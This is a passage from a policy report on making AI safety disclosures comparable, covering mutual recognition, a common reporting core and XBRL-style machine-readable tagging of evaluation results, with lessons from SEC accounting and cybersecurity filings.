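A single global standard would give readers the most comparable reports, if every important government adopted it. Accounting standard setters have worked toward one for half a century and have come close everywhere except the United States, the largest capital market. Countries also change a global text after adopting it, as shown by the SEC's refusal to accept national variants of IFRS without a reconciliation. The lack of US adoption would become a problem sooner for an AI standard, because most leading developers are American. Waiting for the US government to adopt an international standard could leave readers without comparable reports for years.

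**Mutual recognition** lets each government keep its own rules and accept reports that follow another's. This is quick and saves companies from writing two reports. The SEC did this in one direction in 2007, when it accepted IFRS accounts. California's law already allows a narrow version, since the state can let developers meet its incident rules by following a federal rule that is about as strict or stricter.

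Recognition, however, saves work for preparers without helping readers. An American investor can now read a European bank's accounts without a reconciliation, but the allowance of 10 still can't be compared directly with an American bank's 40. Europe could accept a Californian AI transparency report only by giving up some of the information it now receives. Each of the ten pairs among the five regimes might also need its own agreement, with a way to end it if enforcement weakened.

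A variant requiring less work would be to bring back reconciliation. A developer could file its Californian report in Europe with a list of every European item that the report lacked or defined differently. Some of those who wrote to the SEC in 2007 found reconciliations too technical to use, so this would help expert readers more than the public.

Under **a common core with local additions**, governments agree on a short list of definitions and facts, and each can require more. Countries can add to the ISSB's standards in this way. An AI core could contain the facts about each test, the fields for dangerous thresholds and the definitions of incidents. Europe could add confidential evidence, Illinois its audit and Australia its security controls.

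Local additions can gradually outnumber the rules in a shared core of reporting rules, and a government could also weaken the core by changing a definition. A rule against altering the core would limit such changes. If California wanted to count a theft as an incident only when someone was hurt, it could ask developers to mark which thefts had caused injuries, while still requiring them to report every theft. Governments would also be tempted to keep the core so small that nobody objected to it. An independent board could resist this by starting with facts that developers already have and would only need to disclose, such as the number of attempts.

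The common core is the best choice for now because it gives readers some figures they can compare without requiring the United States to give up its own rules, which was too much to ask even for accounting. It would also still work if boards failed to agree, as they did over loan losses, because they could keep collecting the same facts while disagreeing about how to combine them into one number.

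The incident definitions should come first because New York and Australia can still use them. New York's new office can write further reporting rules. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that Australia's legislation is expected to reach parliament in early 2027, and Australia has not yet had to persuade any developer to change a reporting system built around a different definition.

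## Building a machine-readable format

Even if governments agreed on a common core of facts, a hospital's security team would still have to search long PDFs for them. XBRL, the tagging format that American companies use for their accounts, avoids this problem by storing each number with its meaning. This is the feature most worth copying for AI.

### How XBRL tags one figure

Take the software company's $12 million of first-year subscription revenue. The income statement, under the heading "in millions", shows only "12". The tag supplies everything else:

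| Part of the tag | Value | What it tells the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Element | RevenueFromContractWithCustomerExcludingAssessedTax | Which taxonomy entry the number belongs to |
| Company | The company's SEC identification number | Who reported it |
| Period | January 1 to December 31, 2025 | The figure covers a year, not a single day |
| Unit | US dollars | What the number counts |
| Scale | 6 | Multiply the printed 12 by 10⁶ |
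| Decimals | −6 | The company rounded to the nearest million |
| Dimensions | None | The figure covers the whole company |

The taxonomy entry for this element defines it as revenue from delivering promised goods or services to customers, excluding sales taxes, and gives a plain-English label and the GAAP paragraphs behind the definition. A company can still print a different name in its report. The SEC's *Interactive Data To Improve Financial Reporting* (2009), the rule that made tagging compulsory, gives the example of a company that calls its sales "operating revenues" but uses the standard element for "net revenues". Software can find the figure under either name. AI documentation has nothing similar, so usage information that appears under 97 different headings is hard to find and compare.

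Dimensions split a figure into parts. If $9 million of the revenue came from the United States and $3 million from Europe, the company would tag three facts with the same element. The two regional figures would each carry a geographic dimension, and the $12 million total would carry none. The taxonomy also records some arithmetic, such as total liabilities equaling current plus non-current liabilities, so software can check whether the figures add up.

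Companies first filed one document for people and a separate one for computers, and the two could disagree. The SEC (2018) replaced this arrangement with inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the web page that people read. In simplified form, the revenue figure looks like this:

```
<ix:nonFraction
   name="us-gaap:RevenueFromContractWithCustomerExcludingAssessedTax"
   contextRef="year2025" unitRef="USD"
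   scale="6" decimals="-6">12</ix:nonFraction>
```

Software reads the rest of the tag around the "12" that a person sees, and uses "year2025" to find another part of the file that gives the company, the period and any dimensions. According to the CFA Institute's *Data and Technology*, a free viewer lets investors see how a company tagged each number, including its sign and scale. Another tool can pull one disclosure from every company's filing for a chosen period.

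### Who maintains the dictionary

In 2006 the SEC hired XBRL US, a non-profit whose members include companies, audit firms and software makers, to write the American taxonomy. XBRL US included the items that GAAP and SEC regulations require, and others that companies commonly report. The public commented on the draft, and FASB and SEC staff reviewed it.

FASB later took over the taxonomy and now publishes a new version every year. When FASB changes a standard, it drafts the matching tags at the same time and invites comment on them. The SEC had suggested in 2009 that this might happen. Without new tags, software can't find the information a new rule requires. FASB's 2023 rule on income taxes, for instance, would have been much less useful to analysts if companies had no common label for the tax they paid to each country.

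The American dictionary grew to about 17,000 tags, according to Treasury & Risk's *XBRL Tags Pile Up* (2010). The SEC had counted 2,700 in the IFRS dictionary a year earlier. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain the exact item a company wants, but it also makes that item harder to find.

### The rollout and its cost

The SEC began with volunteers in 2005. By January 2, 2009, 125 companies had submitted more than 540 tagged reports. Tagging then became compulsory in three waves:

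| Accounting periods ending on or after | Companies that joined |
| --- | --- |
| June 15, 2009 | About 500 with more than $5 billion of shares in public hands |
| June 15, 2010 | Other large companies, generally above $700 million |
| June 15, 2011 | All the rest, including foreign companies that use IFRS |

In its first year, each company had only the easier work of tagging each number in the main statements and each footnote as a single block of text. From the second year, it also had to tag every number in the footnotes. A manager at R.R. Donnelley, which prepares SEC filings, told Treasury & Risk that this could raise the number of tags per company from about 250 to between 600 and 1,000. Companies moved to inline XBRL in a similar order from 2019 to 2021, starting with the largest.

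The SEC forecast that tagging would take the average company 226 hours of staff time a year over the first three years, plus $27,300 for software and outside help. Credit Suisse thought this was too low. Questionnaire answers from companies that volunteered to tag their filings suggested that most of the work came at the start, since tagging the main statements took them about 125 hours the first time and 17 the second. Volunteers may have been unusually keen or well prepared, so other companies probably had a harder time. An AI developer that replaces its tests with every model would also save less after its first report, because it would have fewer tags to reuse than a company that can keep most of last quarter's.

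### What tagging changed

The SEC hoped tagging would help small investors catch up with large ones. Before tagging, financial data companies retyped figures from filings and sold the results. One took an average of 10.8 days to do this in 2004, and two widely used databases covered only about 70% of the companies that filed with the SEC.

Tagging may at first have widened the information gap between investors. Traders quote a higher price to sell a share than to buy it, and the difference grows when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. Researchers found that in the year after the mandate, this difference increased around the annual reports of companies that had started tagging, relative to similar companies that had not. Trading volume also fell, particularly in small trades. A likely reason is that large investors already had the staff and software to use the data. The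 effect seemed to weaken somewhat in later years. The early evidence conflicts, however. In another comparison, of 428 companies, researchers found that share prices became less volatile after the companies started tagging, and concluded that tagging had reduced the gap.

An AI board could release a free search page together with its format, so that the best-equipped readers don't get a head start. Otherwise the first to benefit might be the developers themselves, who can easily write software to study their competitors' results.

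Better evidence for tagging comes from what companies chose to disclose. Blankespoor (2012), in *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, counted the numbers in the footnotes of 13,969 annual reports for 2006 to 2010. From June 2010, the largest companies had to tag every footnote number, but smaller ones did not yet, and the mandate did not require any company to disclose anything new. The largest companies' footnotes gained about 135 numbers, or 7%, after allowing for factors such as size, profits and footnote length.

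Some of that growth could have come from other accounting rules that took effect in those years. When Blankespoor controlled for disclosures on derivatives and other financial instruments, companies that tagged their footnotes still added about 112 more numbers than the others. The increase was about 160 numbers at companies with complicated businesses, compared with 80 at simpler ones. It was about 90 at companies that many analysts or institutions already followed, compared with 180 at less followed ones. This fits her explanation that companies disclose more when they expect more people to read their disclosures.

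The companies in the two groups differed greatly in size, however, averaging $18.9 billion of publicly held shares in one and $1 billion in the other. More numbers also don't always mean better information. Some companies may have filled empty table cells with zeros to make tagging easier, but leaving out the zeros barely changed the result. *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) compared more closely matched companies and still found an increase.

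Other studies also find benefits. *Can XBRL detailed tagging of footnotes improve financial analysts' information environment?* reports that analysts' forecasts of the next quarter's earnings became more accurate and closer to one another after detailed tagging began. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out that forecasting became easier as the financial crisis receded. A study summarized in the American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption* found that share prices reflected financial information faster once companies switched to inline tags.

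If AI developers reacted as these companies did, they would feel pressure to disclose more when a competitor had completed a field they had left blank. The pressure might be weaker than in finance, because most readers of a safety report have no shares to sell.

### A small AI taxonomy

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an evaluator builds for a model to attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight taxonomy entries are enough to tag this result:

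| Entry | Type | Definition | Tagged value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completions | Element | Scored trials in which the model finished every step without human help | 3 |
| Trials | Element | All scored trials, including failed ones | 10 |
| Test | Dimension | The test and its version | UK AI Security Institute, 32-step range |
| Model version | Dimension | The exact version tested, which may differ from the one on sale | Claude Mythos Preview |
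| Evaluator | Dimension | Who ran the test | UK AI Security Institute |
| Safeguards | Dimension | On, off or partly on | Off (invented) |
| Test harness | Dimension | A published setup that fixes the tools, time and output limits | H1 (invented) |
| Attempts per trial | Dimension | How many tries the model has before the evaluator scores it | 1 |

I invented the safeguards and harness values to complete the example. A real tag would also need the test date and an identifier for the exact model version.

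Tags for AI safety results need an evaluator dimension, because several organizations may test the same model and a reader needs to know which one produced a given result. Accounting tags can omit it because only the company reports its own revenue.

The taxonomy stores the 3 successes and 10 attempts separately because "30%" alone doesn't show how small the sample is. Software needs both counts to calculate a confidence interval. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate would run from about 7% to 65%, so another model that succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts might be no better. Another element could record how many steps the model finished in each attempt, because failing at step 31 shows much more ability than failing at step 1.

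The dictionary could eventually describe skills as well as tests. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. A tag could then link each step of a cyber range to the skill it tests, so readers could compare models that had taken different tests. But experts would first have to agree on which skills a dangerous act requires, and a model might find a route that avoids one of them. A board could therefore tag test results now and add the skills later.

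### A query across developers

Suppose a database also holds three invented results from the same range:

| Model | Evaluator | Safeguards | Harness | Attempts per trial | Completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AI Security Institute | Off | H1 | 1 | 3 of 10 |
| Model B | UK AI Security Institute | Off | H1 | 1 | 3 of 10 |
| Model B | Its developer | Off | H1 | 4 | 8 of 10 |
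| Model C | UK AI Security Institute | Missing | H1 | 1 | 1 of 10 |

A hospital's security team wants to know which models could carry out the whole attack under the same conditions. Its query might be:

```
SELECT model, evaluator, completions, trials
FROM results
WHERE test = 'AISI 32-step range'
  AND safeguards = 'off'
  AND harness = 'H1'
  AND attempts_per_trial = 1
```

The query returns the first two rows, which show equal results. If the taxonomy had no dimension for attempts, the query would also return Model B's 8 of 10, and Model B would look far more dangerous than Claude Mythos Preview. Yet four attempts would raise a 30% success rate to about 76%, so both of Model B's results are consistent with the same ability.

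Model C causes the opposite problem. The query leaves it out without warning because its safeguards field is empty. If the team removed the safeguards condition to include Model C, it could not tell whether the model's result of 1 of 10 meant that it was a weak attacker or a strong one whose safeguards refused most of the work.

Copying XBRL's usual treatment of a missing dimension would make this worse. In accounts, software generally reads a revenue figure with no geographic dimension as the total for all regions, which makes sense because regional revenues add up. Adding success rates with safeguards on and off gives no meaningful total, so an AI taxonomy should have no default values, and the filing system should reject any result with an empty dimension. XBRL can enforce this. The developer could still choose "not applicable" or "not reported", but readers would see that choice and could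 search for every developer that made it.

### Lighter formats

XBRL is powerful but awkward, and most AI developers have no experience with it. JSON is simpler, and programmers already use it every day. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers publish their documentation in JSON as well as in PDFs and web pages, with fields for the model's version, evaluation benchmarks, known limitations and safety measures. But JSON doesn't standardize field names or values, so one developer could write "safeguards: off" while another wrote "mitigations: none". A board would still need to publish a schema listing the permitted fields and values.

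*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposes a one-page visual summary backed by data that a computer can search. Its nine sections cover topics such as the system's intended use, components, use of personal data, human involvement, risks and quality. The underlying format, RDF, stores statements as links, such as "this risk affects this group" and "this measure reduces this risk". A regulator could then search for every system with a risk of discrimination but no measure against it. The paper's example is software that monitors students for signs of cheating in online exams.

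The cards describe one use of a finished product, because they follow the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems. They leave the details of the underlying model to other documents. A card for exam software has no natural place for the number of attempts a model had on a cyber range. The evidence that people would find the cards usable is also limited. In a survey of 23 students, the cards scored 66.3 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, on which about 68 is average, and four students didn't think the cards would help inform the public.

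OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a format from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for describing security controls, such as a rule that two people must approve access to a server. One file lists the controls, a second describes how an organization has put them in place, and a third records what an assessor found. For each control, the assessor can mark the objective "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and attach the evidence.

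| Format | What it describes best | What it lacks for AI test results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XBRL | Numbers with several dimensions | A taxonomy for AI, and developers who know the format |
| JSON with a schema | Whatever the schema defines | Shared definitions, until a board writes them |
| AI Cards | The risks of one use of a product | Detail on how a model performed in a test |
| OSCAL | Security measures and checks on them | A standard way to define and compare scores |

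OSCAL would suit the part of a safety report that covers how a developer protects its model's weights. For test results, the best choice is to copy XBRL's structure of elements and dimensions but write it in JSON. XBRL's developers have already published a JSON version, so an AI board would not have to invent one. The board could also follow inline XBRL and have AI developers publish system cards as web pages with the tags in the text, so that the score people read could not differ from the one in the database.

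### Whether a dozen developers need this

One argument against a taxonomy is that there would be too few AI safety reports to need one. The SEC expected more than 10,000 companies to file tagged accounts, whereas an AI rule might cover a dozen developers, and one analyst could read all of their reports and put the results into a spreadsheet.

Counting developers understates the work, though. If 12 developers each released four models a year and ran 30 tests on each model, once with safeguards on and once with them off, they would produce 2,880 results a year. Outside evaluators would add more. A full-time analyst could keep up, but a hospital could not. Two analysts might also interpret an unclear setting differently. A language model could do much of the copying, but it can't recover a setting that the developer never published.

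People also make bad comparisons when there are only two models. The misleading news comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol involved one benchmark and one company. A tag would let anyone check within seconds whether the two scores came from the same harness, though it wouldn't stop a journalist from copying the wrong number out of a press release.

Cost is a weak reason to refuse a machine-readable format. The SEC estimated that by the fifth year a company would spend 251 staff hours and $27,800 a year on tagging. At the SEC's assumed rate of $250 an hour, the total is about $90,000 a year, or $1.1 million for 12 developers. Each developer probably spends more than that on testing a single model.

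The objection does hold for a dictionary of 17,000 tags, compulsory filing software and an industry of tagging consultants. With so few developers, the board could start with a shared spreadsheet with one row per result and a required column for each dimension. Most of the benefit would come from the column definitions, which also help people who never write a query. The board could convert the spreadsheet to JSON once outside evaluators started to file their own results, because merging the rows by hand would then be too much work.

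## Tagging narrative disclosures

A spreadsheet of test results would leave out most of a system card, because developers use much of it to describe their tests and argue about what the results mean. A structured format can store this text too. Suppose a company writes in its annual report: "Our security chief briefs the board every quarter. Last year it took us nine days to remove an intruder from our network." The company could tag the passage in several ways, from coarse to fine:

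| Method | What the company tags | What software can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One block | The whole passage, as "cybersecurity" | Show it next to another company's passage |
| Nested blocks | The whole passage, plus each sentence under its own topic | Extract only the part about the board |
| Yes-or-no field | "Does a manager report to the board?" Yes | Count the companies that answered no |
| Pick-list | "How often?" Quarterly, from a fixed list | Group companies by their answers |
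| Number in a sentence | 9, as the days taken to remove an intruder | Calculate an average |

Finer tags let software do more, but for each one somebody at the company has to decide whether the words fit.

### The SEC's cybersecurity tags

Since late 2023, public companies have had to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. They must also report a serious attack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. According to XBRL US (2023), they had to start tagging each kind of disclosure one year later. The SEC (2023) argued that tags would let software compare a company's text with the previous year's, or analyze the cybersecurity passages without the rest of the report.

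The taxonomy guide from the SEC (2026) lists ten text blocks and six yes-or-no fields for the annual report. For example, one field records whether a company has made cyber risk part of its wider risk management, and the company explains how in a text block. A report on an attack has text blocks for the attack's nature, scope, timing and impact, and for anything the company doesn't know yet.

Even a yes-or-no field can be hard to apply. In one of the guide's examples, a company writes that a deputy officer "is responsible for Cybersecurity", but the guide tags the sentence "false" in the field for whether any manager is responsible. The SEC seems to have meant the field for whether that manager reports to the board. Software that used only the tag would wrongly record the company as having no manager responsible for cybersecurity.

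The taxonomy is least helpful for numbers. A company must tag every number in these passages separately, but the taxonomy has no standard tags for them. The company would have to invent a tag for the nine days, and another company might invent a different one. In its letter on the *Draft 2024 CYD Taxonomy and Draft CYD Taxonomy Guide*, XBRL US (2024) suggested adding a standard tag for the number of days until a company contains an attack. The March 2026 version of the taxonomy still has no such tag.

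The letter also reports that when firms that prepare filings tried out the draft, a single paragraph often fitted several text blocks, while the text for one block could be scattered across several paragraphs. The firms could tag the same words repeatedly or join the scattered pieces, but XBRL US warned that both might be burdensome and produce data that is hard to use. The SEC then removed a tag that had enclosed the whole report on an attack. Its staff concede that overlapping passages may still be difficult to tag.

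When the SEC wrote the rule, many commenters supported tagging, and one objected that it would add a burden to such an urgent report. Companies' objections in 2026 were mostly about the disclosures themselves. In April, five trade associations for banks and securities firms asked the SEC to repeal or narrow the requirements, partly because no other risk has its own detailed disclosure rule, according to the blog Free Writings (SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026)). CCR, a committee of corporate finance executives, also asked for repeal. XBRL US (2026) urged the SEC to keep structured data.

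A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) says the SEC was still reviewing these and other disclosure rules line by line as of November 23. If the SEC repeals the cybersecurity disclosure rules, companies will have no required cybersecurity disclosures to tag.

### The international and European taxonomies

The ISSB published a digital taxonomy for its two standards in April 2024. The taxonomy combines text blocks of different sizes with numbers, yes-or-no fields and pick-lists. The climate standard, for example, requires a company to say whether a numerical target is absolute, such as a cut in total emissions, or an intensity target, such as a cut in emissions per ton of steel. The company can choose that answer from a list of two options, but it needs text to explain its plan for reaching the target.

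When the ISSB consulted the public on its taxonomy in 2023, it asked how finely to divide the text. Smaller blocks are easier to compare but take more work to tag. The ISSB can't make anyone use its taxonomy, because each country's regulator decides whether companies must tag their reports. Some of the 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards by July 2026 may therefore still accept ordinary PDFs.

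The European Union is shrinking its sustainability taxonomy before making it compulsory. EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's sustainability standards, has cut the number of digital items from 1,227 to 359, according to its *Presentation of the draft list of datapoints and draft XBRL taxonomy* (2026). Most of the reduction comes from the simpler standards that the European Commission adopted in July, after complaints that the old ones were burdensome. EFRAG has also removed most of the overlaps between text blocks, the problem that troubled the American filing firms.

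OneStop ESG (2026) explains that the old standards often asked "whether and how" a company did something, so the taxonomy needed both a yes-or-no field and a text block for the answer. The new standards drop almost all of this wording. Companies will have less to tag, but readers may lose some of the "no" answers. If a company writes nothing about a policy, software can't tell whether it has no policy or chose not to mention one.

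EFRAG took comments on the draft until October 23, 2026, and planned to deliver the final version in November. The Commission and ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, will then decide whether to make it compulsory. EFRAG does not expect it to be compulsory for the 2026 financial year (*Draft List of Datapoints and Draft XBRL taxonomy*, 2026). EFRAG's staff recommend waiting until the first companies have filed tagged reports before adding automatic checks for mistakes.

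### One conclusion at two depths

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that it sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". That sentence gives a claim but not the threshold, the evidence or the evaluator. This invented passage about Model D contains everything a reader would need to judge such a claim:

> Model D has not reached our High cyber threshold, the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Our own staff tested it with safeguards off. It completed 3 of 10 attacks on a simulated network with no active defenders. We stopped each attempt after ten hours, so it might succeed more often with more time. We will release Model D with standard monitoring.

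At the coarse depth, the developer puts one tag, "conclusion on cyber threshold", around the whole passage. A hospital's security team could then pull the corresponding passage from every system card and read them side by side. Software could also compare the passage with the one for the previous model and show, for example, that the developer had dropped the sentence about the ten-hour limit. But someone would have to read every passage to find out how many developers relied only on their own staff.

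At the fine depth, the developer tags six parts separately:

| Part | Type of field | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Pick-list: reached, not reached, cannot tell | Not reached |
| Threshold | Text | "the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help" |
| Evidence | Numbers and test conditions | 3 completions in 10 trials; safeguards off; no active defenders |
| Evaluator | Pick-list: developer, outsider, both | Developer |
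| Caveat | Text and a number | "it might succeed more often with more time"; limit of 10 hours |
| Decision | Pick-list and text | Release; "standard monitoring" |

The security team could now list every "not reached" conclusion that no outsider had tested, or every one based on fewer than 20 trials. It could also find the developers that had left the caveat blank.

A search of these fields could still mislead the team. Two developers' "not reached" answers would match in a table even if their thresholds differed, as they do for biological weapons. A column of "not reached" answers would also hide a weakness in the argument that readers can see in the full passage. The threshold concerns well-defended networks, but the test network had no defenders, so the test can't show how the model would do against a defended one.

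An AI board should therefore require one tag for the whole text block and separate tags for the six fields inside it. Readers who find a field through a search could then go straight to the argument around it. Two layers should be enough, since the American filing firms had difficulties because many text blocks overlapped on the same words.

### Whether language models make tags unnecessary

A language model can split the Model D passage into its six parts within seconds and might also detect the mismatch between the threshold and the test. If readers can use a model this way, developers may not need to tag anything.

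In 2025 tests, language models made many mistakes with company filings. *FinTagging* (2025) separately tested how well models found facts in a filing and how well they matched those facts to the right entries in the American accounting taxonomy. The models were good at finding facts but struggled to choose between closely related entries. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) used 537 expert-written questions about SEC filings, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right. Many of those questions required analysis, so the score understates how well o3 could find a single fact. Newer models are much more capable than the ones in either test and would probably make far fewer mistakes.

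In a 2026 project, Saeri and colleagues had a language model read passages from 200 companies' public documents and decide whether each company acknowledged each of 24 AI risks. People reviewed all 4,800 answers, one for each company and risk. Even if the model had been right 98% of the time, 96 answers would have been wrong, and people would have had to check the answers to find them.

But asking developers for tags has benefits besides accuracy. Even a perfect model can't recover information that a system card leaves out, such as who ran a test, whereas a compulsory field requires the developer to provide it. Readers using different models could also interpret an ambiguous sentence differently, and the developer could later deny having meant either interpretation. If the developer itself selects "not reached", it is accountable for that statement, just as an American public company is legally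 responsible for the tags in its filings.

Outsiders can't easily get a company to confirm that they have read its disclosures correctly. Saeri and colleagues emailed 178 companies, inviting them to correct errors or add missing documents. The emails reached 173 of them, and only 16 replied. The others may have had nothing to correct, but their silence doesn't confirm the results.

Developers have a reason to choose the most flattering tags, while readers who tag the text with a language model do not. Each method can therefore be used to check the other. A developer could use a language model to draft its tags and have a named employee approve them. The board's staff could then run a different model over the same text and ask the developer about any differences. If 12 developers each released four models a year and reported on five thresholds for each one, they would fill in 1,440 fields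 a year. If the second model's tags differed in 5% of those fields, the staff would have 72 to look into.

Language models weaken the case for dividing text into many small tagged blocks, since software can find a particular sentence without a tag. An AI standards board should focus on fields where the developer's own answer matters, such as the claim, the evaluator and the test conditions.

### Stock answers

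A fixed list makes answers easy to compare, but it lets a developer choose the safest option without much thought. If all 12 developers selected "both" for the evaluator, readers couldn't tell a developer that gave outsiders two months from one that gave them an afternoon.

Free text doesn't prevent stock answers either. The SEC believed its cybersecurity rule was specific enough to discourage them. But in a survey of S&P 100 companies, 40% of the answers on whether cyber risks had seriously affected the company, or were likely to, largely repeated the rule's wording (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*). Some of those companies may have had nothing to report, and a lawyer would advise them to stay close to the rule.

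Disclosures about AI have the same weakness. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis showing that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports. They also cite a study that found only boilerplate on AI risks at companies such as Netflix and Salesforce. They nevertheless recommend the cybersecurity rule as a model for AI, because companies now report attacks faster and in a more comparable way.

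Companies can also defend vague answers by saying that details would help attackers. The SEC reviewed this argument in 2023 and cited a study that found no significant link between how specific a company's disclosures were and whether it was later attacked. The SEC cautioned that the finding might not apply to its new rule, which required more detail than the existing rules explicitly did. The argument is stronger for some parts of an AI safety report, such as the steps of a successful attack, but the name of an evaluator or the length of a test would help an attacker very little.

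Stock answers are even less informative when the question is poorly written. One of the SEC's yes-or-no fields covers whether cyber risks have affected a company or are likely to, so a "yes" could mean that harm has occurred or only that it is likely. XBRL US pointed out that a short label in the draft taxonomy mentioned only the past, which would have made companies that only expected harm look as if they had already suffered it. The SEC later removed all the short labels, but the field still combines the two questions. An AI taxonomy should limit each field to one question, for example by using separate fields for whether an outsider tested the model and whether the result changed the company's decision.

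The board could also require developers to support each choice with a fact. A developer that selected "outsider" would have to name the evaluator and say how many days the evaluator had with the model. One that selected "cannot tell" would have to explain in a sentence what evidence was missing, so that the option didn't become an easy way to avoid the question. If nearly every developer chose the same option for a year, the board's staff could read the passages tagged with it and split the option wherever they found substantive differences.

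## Custom tags and tagging errors

No taxonomy has a tag for every fact that a company might report. When an American company finds no tag that fits, the SEC lets it create its own, called a custom tag or an extension element. People can still read a number with a custom tag, but software can't match it to comparable numbers from other companies.

Suppose the software company reports its $12 million of subscription revenue under a tag it invented, CloudPlanRevenue. An investor who searches every filing for the standard revenue element gets no result for this company, and may not notice that it is missing from a list of thousands.

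### Justified and needless custom tags

A rule quoted in the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) lets a company create a custom tag "if and only if" the standard list has no appropriate one, and a company may not create one just because it dislikes the standard name.

| What the company reports | Is a custom tag justified? |
| --- | --- |
| Nine days to remove an intruder, for which the taxonomy has no tag | Yes |
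| Ordinary revenue that it calls "operating revenues" | No, it can use the standard tag under its own name |
| One figure for both basic and diluted earnings per share | No, it should give the figure both standard tags |
| An item that gained a standard tag in the latest taxonomy | No longer |

Basic earnings per share divides profit by the shares that exist, while the diluted figure also counts shares that stock options could add. If both come to $2.00, a company may report them on one line and create a combined tag for it, so a search for either standard figure fails. XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2025) lists this error among the five types its checks found most often in 2024.

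Unnecessary custom tags were common from the start. *Flex or Break?*, a study by the accounting researcher Roger Debreceny and colleagues, examined custom tags in a subset of filings from April 2009 to June 2010. For 40% of these tags, the taxonomy already had an element with the same meaning. Companies were new to tagging then, so the share has probably fallen.

The overall share of custom tags has fallen only a little, from 20% of companies' line-item tags in annual reports in 2014 (Compliance Week) to 17% in 2024 (XBRL US, 2025). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the SEC left text tags out of its earlier counts and later included them. They also don't show how many custom tags were unnecessary.

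Some causes of custom tagging have little to do with a company's business. Of the companies that used custom tags for more than half of their line items in 2014, 96% were smaller companies, and the SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* suggests that filing software was partly responsible. The size of the taxonomy also matters. Foreign companies that use the IFRS taxonomy, which is much smaller than the American one, had a custom rate of 42% in 2019 when footnotes were included, according to XBRL US (2020). But CFA Institute's *For The EU* (2021) says that the thousands of elements in the American taxonomy lead companies to tag similar items differently.

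A company could also use custom tags to make an embarrassing number hard to find. Fortune's *One step backward for corporate accountability* (2014) raised this suspicion without proving it. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) concludes that excessive use reflects weaknesses in a company's disclosures, which SEC reviews reduce. But complicated businesses may need more custom tags. FEI Daily's *Measuring Accounting Disclosure Complexity with XBRL* reports that filings with more custom tags tend to have more complex and lower-quality accounting. A high rate of custom tags is therefore a good reason for a regulator to look at a filing, but it doesn't prove the company is hiding anything.

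Tagging may even have made accounts less comparable at first. *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (Dhole, Lobo and colleagues, 2015) found that comparability declined in the first years after the SEC made tagging compulsory. *Impact of XBRL on financial statement structural comparability* found an improvement, but it measured how companies arrange their statements. Both findings could be right, since companies can lay out their accounts the same way and still report figures that are hard to compare.

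### Wrong sign, scale, period or element

Even a company that uses only standard tags can make mistakes. Suppose the software company has revenue of $12 million and costs of $7 million in 2025, so its profit is $5 million:

| Error | What the company enters | What software concludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong sign | Costs of −7, because the page prints them as "(7)" | Profit is 12 − (−7) = $19 million |
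| Wrong scale | Revenue of 12 with a scale of 9 instead of 6 | Revenue is $12 billion |
| Wrong period | 2024 as the year | The company earned the $12 million a year earlier |
| Wrong element | The tag for revenue including sales taxes | The $12 million contains taxes |

The sign error occurs because the element for costs already stands for an amount to subtract. *Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the sums in early filings were correct and found errors in a quarter of the filings by the first 400 companies. The main cause was that companies mishandled the taxonomy's built-in assumptions about debits and credits.

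Later counts vary. *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*, which relays figures from a financial data company, puts sign errors in about 50% of filings and scale errors in 8% to 12%. XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* reports that, as of about 2020, 34% of recent filings contained at least one error. The counts probably used different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much filings improved. A filing with hundreds of correct tags and one wrong one also counts as a filing with an error.

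### How regulators and XBRL US catch mistakes

The Data Quality Committee at XBRL US writes free automated checks that companies can run before they file. One check flags negative values for elements that should never be negative. Another flags two share counts if one is more than 100 times the other. The members of the center that funds the committee include software and filing firms and the accountants' institute, according to XBRL US (2016).

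The checks seem to work on the errors they cover. XBRL US's *DQC Results* reports that these errors fell by 64% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, after the first checks appeared. The group was evaluating its own checks, and better filing software may have contributed to the drop. By October 2026 the group had 202 checks, according to XBRL US's *SEC Reporting*.

FASB puts some of the checks into a separate taxonomy, and the SEC's filing system warns any company that fails one of them. XBRL US told SEC staff in 2025 that errors under the checks added to this system had fallen each year. Foreign companies had higher error rates, perhaps because the system had no checks for IFRS filings. Most of the errors under one check came from a single service provider, so correcting one provider's software could fix many companies' filings.

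General reminders to companies about tagging errors are easier to ignore than the letters SEC staff send to individual companies. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* lists a November 2019 notice about scale errors in public float, the value of the shares that outsiders hold. In July 2025 the SEC wrote about the same error again after finding it in annual reports for 2024 (XBRL US, 2025). For errors in filing fee data, the SEC went further in March 2026 and began suspending the filing instead of sending a warning (XBRL US, 2026).

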